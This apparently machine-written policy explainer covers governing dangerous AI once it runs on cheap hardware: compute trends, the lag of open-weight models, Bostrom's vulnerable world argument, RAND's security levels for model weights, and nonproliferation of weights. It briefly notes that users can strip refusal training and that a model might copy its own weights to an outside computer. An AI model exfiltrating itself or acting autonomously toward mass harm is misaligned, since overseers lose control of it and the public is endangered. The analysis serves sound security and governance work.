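# Alternatives to monitoring all computation once dangerous AI is cheap

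## Cheap dangerous AI and what monitoring every processor would involve

Compute governance means controlling artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it needs. Governments already do this to a modest extent. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. The method suits a period when powerful AI is expensive, because few organisations can afford to build it and their data centres are hard to hide.

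Controlling AI through computing power becomes less effective over time, because an ability that needs a giant data centre when it first appears needs less computing power every year. Dangerous AI here means AI that can give a small group the means of mass destruction, or cause it by acting on its own. Once such a model runs on ordinary hardware, controlling it through computing power would require universal computation oversight, which means monitoring every processor able to run it, including small and privately owned machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that very extensive surveillance might be the only thing that could save a civilisation in roughly that position. Other proposals focus instead on the models, the knowledge and materials needed for weapons, would-be attackers, or a society's defences.

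### Compute, weights and open models

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to calculate an output from an input. The computing power this takes is called "compute." In training, developers pass huge amounts of data through the network and repeatedly adjust the weights until the outputs are good. Running the finished model is called inference.

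Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes far more chips than running it. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which most AI runs. The same model can then run on a cluster of only a few. Its weights are stored as a file. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model without repeating the training.

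The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that developers who release weights can no longer monitor use, ban abusers or withdraw the model. Users can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The developer cannot reverse any of this. AISI also lists benefits, including private hosting, adaptation to special tasks, and safety research that needs access to the weights.

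*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, because chips are physical objects and the others are all easy to share. Training at scale takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, regulators can count them, and a small number of firms dominate several steps in making them. These advantages apply to large-scale computing and fade as the scale shrinks.

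### Why a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

Spending on the newest models keeps rising because developers keep aiming for greater capability. But a rule meant to keep one particular ability out of circulation targets a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching that level falls every year.

Better algorithms are a large part of why dangerous AI becomes cheaper to train. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of around six each year, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. If a training run takes N chips today and the compute it needs falls by a factor of r each year, one chip could do the same run in the same time after ln N / ln r years. Starting from 10,000 chips, that is about eight years at a factor of 3, five years at a factor of 6, and a little over two years at a factor of 60. These figures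 extrapolate a trend and are not a forecast, since a single chip may lack the memory for the job and the trend may not hold over so many orders of magnitude. Barnett says that if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

Chips are also improving, including those in laptops, which brings the date closer. Models are shrinking too, because developers have learned to get the same performance from fewer weights and to store each weight with fewer digits (quantization), so a model fits into less memory. These improvements have helped lower prices. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test) has fallen by a factor of roughly five to ten each year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Prices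 are a rougher guide than compute, because economic forces account for part of the fall, along with hardware and algorithms.

The last cause is copying, which bypasses the cost curve. Someone who downloads finished weights pays nothing for training, so from the day of release a dangerous ability costs them only the inference, however expensive the model was to build.

### How far open models trail

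How soon that day comes depends on the lag between closed and open models. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimated lag of around three months for October 2025.

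AISI tested only cyberattack skills, running two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its 2025 tests. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long run on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed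 models had made in April 2026.

Later estimates differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. When AISI and its American counterpart tested a newer open model, Kimi K3, The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, and that its safeguards did not stop it from assisting with them. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, which Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put six to seven months behind. In November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that the gap for Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could grow to nine months because of tighter American rules on renting out chips and new obstacles to distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Yet on 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far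 Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured Kimi K3.1 Pro at 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo at 177.

Some of this conflict may come from how the lag is measured. A lag in days is the time since the frontier was at the open model's current level, so a sudden jump at the frontier can open a wide gap in ability before it adds many days to the lag. Estimates also depend on which skills are tested, and cyber skills seem to spread more slowly than general ability. Still, every recent estimate lies between three and nine months. Differences within that range hardly affect whether a fixed ability will spread, but they do affect how long defenders have to prepare, a period that the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

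Open models trail by only a few months partly because some developers choose to publish their weights. If those developers stopped, capabilities would spread more slowly, as training gets cheaper.

### What already fits on ordinary hardware

The models that ordinary machines can run are a little further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the true lag may be longer.

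*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), by Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed study of what such machines could do for an attacker. Puri collected scores for over 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six tests. To estimate the model size needed for a given score, Puri took the models that had beaten that score by a given date and found the 25th percentile of their sizes. By this measure, the size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

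Puri next asked how much computing a real campaign of harm would take. The study took historical cases, such as automated posting around the Brexit vote and a fraud that cost a company millions of dollars, and worked out what text, images or audio an AI model would have to generate for each. Puri measured how much computing each piece took on an older data-centre GPU and varied the assumptions many times to get a range. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten of the older GPUs, which a buyer could find second-hand for thousands of dollars, were enough for even the upper estimates for all of them.

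The simulated campaigns involve fraud, deepfakes and disinformation, which are far from mass destruction, and the result does not show that AI capable of mass destruction would run on the same machines. Puri also notes that benchmark scores can overstate usefulness, because developers may fit their models to the tests, and that all the simulations assume models below 30 billion weights, which may not yet be good enough to carry out the campaigns. The study supports fairly well the narrower claim that rules starting at a high compute threshold do not cover this kind of misuse, since every model Puri considered falls below the EU's threshold and runs on hardware that export controls do not restrict.

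Lowering the threshold would not help much. Puri also measured ordinary workloads, including speech transcription, spam detection and protein-structure prediction, and each needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore block this ordinary work too. Puri argues that compute limits would not necessarily limit the damage from attacks either, because an attack that uses little computing can still do great harm. Someone using AI to design a pathogen, for example, might need very little computing.

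### From watching training to watching everything

Barnett's paper describes a regime that could work before dangerous models exist. States would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and gather all AI chip clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes training much more efficient, and let other states verify all of these measures. People could keep using existing models freely, because those models are not catastrophically dangerous.

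Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can run it on a few chips, so the authorities have to control inference as well as training. Barnett concludes that they would have to consolidate and monitor even small clusters able to run it. Deleting the model does not remove the need for this monitoring, since there is no proven way to verify that every copy is gone. If the weights leak or someone publishes them, and the model is small enough for an unmonitored cluster, Barnett thinks that stopping people from running it could become effectively impossible. These problems may also arise early, because Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes models that could greatly speed up AI research or that someone could modify into something worse. However, some abilities appear only when a model reasons for a very long time, and if the dangerous ones need enough computing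 to do so, they might be limited to large clusters for a while.

Barnett describes monitoring inference either by looking for forbidden work, such as weapons development, or by verifying that a chip runs only approved models. To do either on every capable machine, the authorities would have to find the machines, including smuggled chips and those in military sites, and then attach a device or install software that the owner cannot defeat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for overseeing chips and rates how close each is to use. The five monitoring mechanisms would provide little monitoring of private machines.

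| Mechanism | Readiness, according to Ansari | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Usable now | Do not cover privately owned machines |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Usable now with cooperative providers | 95% accurate in tests, but untested against deliberate evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near term | A customer can split work among providers |
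| Monitoring of electricity use | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot by itself tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Meters built into the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototypes |

Only a meter built into the chip would stay with the processor in a home or small office. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Machines already sold would remain outside the system unless the authorities collected or replaced them. In addition, most of the mechanisms in the table are meant to detect training, but the threat from a finished model is that someone runs it.

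Monitoring every processor would carry risks and be hard to enforce. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy, leaks of sensitive commercial and strategic information, and the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance in general. They advise policymakers to exclude small-scale computing, which a universal system would have to include. Some owners would evade the rules, and some states would refuse inspection. According to Barnett, an international regime might need the backing of military force in extreme cases, and where states do not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch chips off altogether and lose the economic value of running AI on them.

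Five kinds of measures act on something other than processors. Developers and governments can keep the weights of dangerous models from spreading. They can withhold hazardous knowledge by classifying research or removing the knowledge from training data. They can control the materials that weapons need, or reduce the number of people willing to cause mass destruction. Defenders can deploy aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its legitimate principals intend within the limits they set, widely enough to stop attacks. Some of these measures may work better alongside partial compute oversight, which covers only chip production, large clusters or cloud providers. For each measure, the question is how long it can keep working as AI with a given ability gets cheaper, and whether it can work at all if nobody monitors small machines.

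## The argument that only surveillance could be enough

The best-known argument for watching everyone covers technology in general, including AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

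The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit a crime that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. States also have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments have widely varying motives, and while many pursue money, power or comfort, a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them.

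Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's population. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies.

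### The premises

Bostrom describes several kinds of vulnerability. Some arise because states gain by striking first, or because billions of people each do a little damage. Cheap AI that helps with weapons fits best under what he calls Type-1, where mass destruction becomes too easy, and the case for surveillance rests mainly on that type. It has four steps:

1. Some future technology may let individuals or small groups devastate civilisation.
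2. Among all the people able to use it, a few would.
3. Secrecy, control of materials, deterrence, caution and changing people's motives each fail against some technologies of this kind.
4. General protection therefore requires policing that stops almost every attempt in advance, and police can do that only if they watch everyone closely.

The argument that a few people would use such a technology depends on how many would have it. Each person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, so if millions of people have the means, some will act. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide today. He also points to Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

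A technology that does more damage per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. If a year's work by such a team could instead release a disease that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

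### Easy nukes

Bostrom tests the countermeasures on an imagined history in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later research showed that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

Szilard would first try secrecy. He could ask the physicists most likely to make the same discovery to stop publishing, as he did in reality. Few would listen unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the idea. He might then persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. The government could not give its reasons in public, so the physicists it had put out of work would start guessing, and some would guess correctly. One of them would tell friends, or publish the secret in protest.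 Laboratory staff would leak it, and spies would carry it abroad. Even without leaks, scientists in other countries would discover it themselves.

Controlling materials would also fail, because no government could remove metal from an economy. It could ban glassmaking and seize batteries, but old panes would remain for years and some people would hide their batteries. Harsh punishment would not stop attackers who are willing to die. If one inventor were more cautious, it would achieve almost nothing, since anyone else could still make the bomb. Changing people's motives would have to work on nearly everyone, because an attack might need only one person in each of several hundred cities.

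In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, several cities are destroyed and the state then resorts to paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. Survivors would still remember how to make one, so the danger would return once they had glass and electricity again.

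In the real world, control of materials has worked much better. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has had one. The thought experiment removes this protection by assumption, so it is not evidence of how likely an easy weapon is. But it does show that the protection depended on a fact of physics that nobody chose, and that none of the other countermeasures could have replaced it.

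### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom's conclusion is about general protection, the ability to deal with whatever black ball turns up. He accepts that targeted measures can give partial protection against particular threats. For biology, he suggests background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of key materials and equipment, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. He thinks it might be prudent to start with these measures, though he warns that their protection might be temporary.

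He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims to have found one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, which carries more weight the more probable the hypothesis is. He deliberately says little about the reasons against, and he does not conclude that governments should build a surveillance state.

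These concessions matter for AI because a government that fears one specific use, such as help with making a pathogen, needs only a measure that works against that use. It needs a general solution only if it expects threats it cannot identify in advance, or if every targeted measure against the known threats fails.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very effective preventive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", using intentionally Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. When the software finds something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer through the tag, or send a drone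 or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors check the officers for abuse.

Bostrom supposes that the cost falls to around $140 per person per year, and calculates that monitoring the whole world would then take less than 1% of world GDP. For the nearly eight billion people alive in 2019, that price comes to a little over $1 trillion a year. He thinks the system would then plausibly pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

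Surveillance inside each country would not be enough. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom says the world could not accept even one such state, so he adds strong global governance to the requirements. Building a surveillance system would take many years, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, so a government would have to build the system in advance and keep it on standby. Bostrom admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future ruler would only have to switch on.

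### Whether such a technology will come

The argument needs at least a fair chance that a black ball exists. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, offers a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen sees a range of positions between this and Bostrom's hypothesis. Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern all possible future technologies, most of which nobody will ever discover.

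Nielsen says that for most of his life he implicitly believed in the friendly world, but he now takes the vulnerable one seriously. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Ordinary fires would not burn there, so its inhabitants would have no reason to fear fire until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. By then, a single spark with a little oxygen might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but he uses the example to illustrate how a civilisation could live beside such a danger for a long time without suspecting it.

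Some historical evidence supports the sceptics. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a lone person could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. Hanson also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear bombs and AK-47 rifles score about equally per dollar on an index of lethality, and that there is no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

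Sandberg adds that the heavier weapons need large support teams. If that is why the trend has stayed flat, the trend may not hold once AI can do much of a support team's work. Even without AI, a flat trend is weak evidence about a single exceptional invention. In *The future of surveillance*, Garfinkel says that the world would probably need very pervasive surveillance if anyone could build nuclear weapons from household materials, but that nobody knows whether any future technology will be like that.

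A critic can also doubt that the few willing people would be dangerous. Terrorists who see mass killing as a means to a political goal might accept a compromise. Those who want destruction for its own sake are fewer, and they may be too isolated or incompetent to manage it. Only people with the motive, the knowledge and the means are a threat, and so far terrible attacks have been much rarer than the number of angry people would suggest. This seems right about the past, but cheap AI could weaken the argument by helping people whose lack of skill has held them back. Even a very small group is too large if one success would be enough to kill billions.

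### Whether faster progress would be safer

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that political liberty and rapid invention may protect people better than control does, even if some possible inventions would by default destroy civilization. Many dangerous technologies have possible antidotes. For example, cheap vaccines, better protective equipment and stronger immune systems would all reduce the threat of bioterrorism. If every civilization-destroying invention has a possible antidote, developing more technologies at once makes it less likely that the danger arrives without its antidote.

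Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one danger and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the danger comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw five at a time, both come out together with probability 4/9, and the danger comes out first only about 28% of the time.

But the result holds only if an antidote is possible. Bostrom allows that some technologies may favor destruction however far science advances, and with those, faster progress only brings disaster sooner. The calculation also assumes that an antidote works as soon as it is invented. A vaccine must be tested, produced and delivered to billions of people, while an attacker may need to act only once. Bostrom prefers to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. The essay objects that governments are bad at telling them apart, and that bans tend to bind law-abiding researchers more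 than dangerous regimes.

### Whether the watchers would be worse

The essay's other objection is that a global surveillance state could itself be the catastrophe, since the human actions that have come nearest to Bostrom's threshold were conquests and mass killings by states. A government that had to control the whole world would have reasons to crush dissent and hold back any invention that threatened its position. Bostrom shows that such a government could reduce the risk of catastrophe, but not that it would choose to. Hanson also worries about competence, because he thinks existing forms of governance handle extreme scenarios especially badly.

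Even a well-run panopticon would have drawbacks. People who know that everything is recorded may become more guarded and conventional, even if the officials are honest, the system almost never errs, voters everywhere have approved it and it covers every country. Bostrom accepts this. Dishonest officials would use the system to stay in power. If some countries stay outside it, attackers can work from there. If it often errs, it will miss real attacks, and other defences will weaken because everyone trusts it.

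Errors would also harm a very large number of innocent people. If Bostrom's one in a million is the share of people who are dangerous, a system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would accuse about a thousand innocent people for every real plotter. Bostrom guesses that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even that ratio would require the system to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in ten thousand.

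Bostrom replies that a careful project started in calm times might forestall a more brutal one started in a crisis. Designers could also require several independent parties to agree before the system operates, and show officials only the information they legitimately need, though he says that whether this would work in practice needs further study. He might also accept some added risk of tyranny to prevent a worse outcome. One reader of the essay defends him by saying he calls mass surveillance necessary only where a single attack could kill billions. That is a little too narrow, because Bostrom also says that a general ability to cope with Type-1 inventions would require mass surveillance.

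The claim that only surveillance could protect against every black ball can be true despite the danger of tyranny. But that danger makes it much harder to conclude that anyone should build the system, because the safeguards would have to hold for as long as the vulnerability lasts, possibly forever. Governments and AI companies are already in conflict over whether to allow more limited surveillance. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* recounts how Anthropic angered the US Department of War by refusing to give up its ban on domestic bulk surveillance.

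### Watching people and watching processors

Bostrom's panopticon would watch people, while universal computation oversight would watch processors. The panopticon's cameras would see what a user typed and what appeared on the screen, so it would not need access to any chip. It could catch someone asking an AI model for help with a weapon, or building one without AI. It would be much less useful against an AI system acting on its own, because there might be no suspicious person to see. Monitoring processors would cover that case better, but it would miss an attacker who worked from printed notes.

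So someone could accept Bostrom's whole argument without concluding that authorities must monitor every processor. Nielsen thinks surveillance lends itself more to monopoly and prevention than computation does, and he suggests trying to design a form of it that provably protects liberty. Christiano (2018), in *Surveil things, not people*, worries that one person's share of the world's resources may someday be enough to destroy the world, but he would monitor objects rather than people.

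### Four tests for the alternatives

Bostrom's argument gives four tests for any measure that might make universal monitoring unnecessary.

A measure may cover only some threats. Guarding uranium works against real nuclear weapons but would do nothing against hypothetical ones made of glass. Similarly, a measure that stops AI from helping with one type of weapon may have no effect on cyberattacks, or on an AI system that acts without human help.

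How long the measure lasts also matters. In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability ends when people can afford to stop the technology from doing unacceptable damage. Ten years of secrecy would be enough if the defence took eight years to build, but not if it took thirty. Delay can be worthwhile even without a permanent solution. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) similarly thought that solving the problem of controlling AI would only delay the need for global coordination but was still valuable.

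Another test is how many failures the world could tolerate. Suppose 1,000 groups attempt an attack and a measure stops 99% of them, so about ten succeed. Civilisation would survive if each attack destroyed part of a city, though the result would be terrible, but the measure would have failed if one success could kill billions. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 1,000, it could let through only about one attempt in 10,000. The same test applies to countries, since some measures still work when a few governments refuse to join, while other measures fail.

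Finally, how much a measure reduces liberty depends on how many people it restricts, how much power it gives to whoever runs it, and whether a later government could undo it. Licensing a few uranium plants restricts a small industry, while making everyone wear a camera around their neck restricts the whole population and may be impossible to reverse once the people in charge rely on it.

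## Keeping the weights of dangerous models from spreading

When a company first trains a dangerous model, it holds the only copies of the weights. If it could keep them from spreading, owners of small machines would have nothing dangerous to run, and the authorities could monitor a handful of companies instead of every processor. Controlling the weights is therefore the most direct alternative to monitoring all computation, and it would restrict far fewer people. It fails if the weights leave the company or if someone else produces an equally capable model.

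### Permanent nonproliferation at its strongest

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for such a policy. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They want states to keep AI that could help make weapons away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, much as great powers have long denied them fissile material and chemical precursors. The policy would secure chips, information and the models that companies offer to the public.

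Anyone selling high-end AI chips would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, check camera feeds and confirm that owners had destroyed the chips they reported as obsolete. Changes to firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could make a chip report which country it was in, or stop working unless regularly authorised.

Information security would protect the weights and the research behind them. Companies would give access to the weights only to staff who needed it and would watch for insiders who might leak them. Governments would help companies vet employees and would share intelligence about hackers. States would also agree never to allow the release of weights for models as skilled as an expert virologist.

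The remaining safeguards apply to models that a company runs on its own servers. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and use filters to check questions and answers. Identity checks would let a real virologist do work that an anonymous account could not. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect each layer to catch some of what the others miss, and they cite AI systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got past their safeguards. These protections work only if the company keeps the weights from others, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

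The best argument for the plan is that rivals could agree to it without trusting each other. The United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms out of self-preservation, and it helped secure weapons material in Russia after the Soviet collapse. Two states racing to build better AI would both still be safer if terrorists had no AI that could help with weapons. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, so a government that waits for proof of harm will be too late to restrict them.

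Hendrycks and colleagues do not aim to keep weights from other superpowers. They call the necessary security implausible because it could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. They write that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They are concerned about theft by a rival superpower, but think public release may be a far greater threat because terrorists are much more likely than governments to use a biological weapon.

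### Stopping theft

Better security mainly prevents theft. The usual scale for measuring security comes from RAND (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
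| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Good industry practice everywhere, with no gaps |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Critical protections built into hardware, four independent layers |
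| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network except when in use for customers, eight independent layers |

The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

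Work on SL5 has since produced a standard and a facility design, but neither shows that any company has reached that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) says to plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models, with fixed software and limited connections to the outside. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still calls protecting weights from top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

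In *Security*, an undated talk, Thiergart said that nobody states publicly which security level they have reached. She estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on SL4. Company policies offer some evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. That list is close to SL3. It left out targeted attacks by states, for which Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

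SL3 is also roughly the level that Hendrycks and his co-authors ask for, since they aim to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders but not superpowers. If Thiergart is right, the better laboratories may be close to SL3. A state that stole the weights would have its own reasons to guard them, so its theft would not directly give them to terrorists. But the state's staff and computers might be easier to attack than the original developer's.

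A model might also copy its own weights to an outside computer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats this as a kind of insider threat and expects defences against spies to cover much of it, but the current version has no measures specific to misaligned AI.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two cases are a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Neither model was dangerous in the sense used here, and both companies protected their weights less than a company guarding a dangerous model would, so the cases are better evidence that leaks cannot be undone than of how often they will occur.

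### Deliberate release

Security cannot stop a model's owner from publishing its weights. RAND leaves published models out of its framework because guarding one copy of a file is pointless when anyone can download it. Preventing release takes a law or agreement that binds every developer in every country who can build such a model.

Companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). A treaty between governments would therefore work only if each government controlled its own companies. The United States and China would matter most, since they have most of the world's computing power, but a third country could still break the agreement once a dangerous model became cheap enough to train there.

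Existing policy is far from a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models. The EU's AI Act exempts open-weight models from some documentation duties, but not models it classes as posing systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights, and the Act sets no level of ability above which publication is illegal. In the United States, the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models. China's State Council called for support for open-source AI the following month, and Chinese companies have since published several of the strongest open-weight models. None of these policies includes the limit on expert-level AI virologists that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose.

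In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that real enforcement of limits on the spread of models would require governments to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps restrict paid access to capable models. They fear that these controls would keep expanding as AI improved, and ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. They cite American encryption policy as a warning. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

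A ban limited to open models with expert-level virology skills would partly answer Kapoor and Narayanan, because it targets one ability and leaves most open models legal. It would also be easier to defend than the encryption rules, since a pathogen can kill far more people than a secret message. But regulators would need a reliable test of whether a model had reached that level, and of what it could do after users modified it. Klyman and Piliero point out that users can cheaply remove a model's guardrails and train it further on dangerous data.

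### Imitation through outputs

Distillation copies a model's abilities from its outputs, so physical security and encryption for the weights do not prevent it. The company can limit how much each customer uses the model, check who the customers are and look for suspicious patterns of use. But a company that sells access cannot withhold all the outputs. The specialists RAND interviewed agreed that it was very uncertain how feasible such attacks were and how well many of the defences worked.

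Refusals probably limit what an imitator can learn directly about weapons, though general skill in science or programming could still carry over. The imitator also needs chips to train the new model, so partial compute oversight could slow imitation while training still takes a large cluster. The surest protection is to use the model only inside the company. That may become more attractive, because *SL5 Standard for AI Security* expects more of frontier models' value to come from automated research inside the company and less from customers. However, the public, including people working on defences, would lose access.

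### Independent retraining

Someone without access to a dangerous model can still train one. RAND notes that this takes large amounts of computing power, training data and good algorithms. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023. Costs like these keep most terrorist groups out for now, but the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year.

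Suppose that the first dangerous model costs $1 billion to train, and that a group can spend $1 million. If the cost falls in step with the compute needed, the group must wait for a thousandfold drop. At the rates of decline given earlier, that takes a little over six years at a factor of 3 a year, just under four at a factor of 6, and less than two at a factor of 60. The wait would be shorter if chips also became cheaper, and longer if the group didn't know the best training methods, which a small group might not.

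Keeping those methods secret could lengthen the wait, but methods are harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that weights are a single digital object, while a useful insight may be in code, documents, messages or somebody's memory. An employee can pass it on in a short conversation. The paper's main recommendation is to divide knowledge so that few people have a complete picture. Protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Even perfect secrecy at one company would not stop another from making the same discovery.

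### Why one loss is permanent

A developer can't rule out theft of a model's weights by checking that its own copy is intact, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. With nuclear material, inspectors can detect theft by weighing a shipment before and after transit, since stealing part of it leaves less behind.

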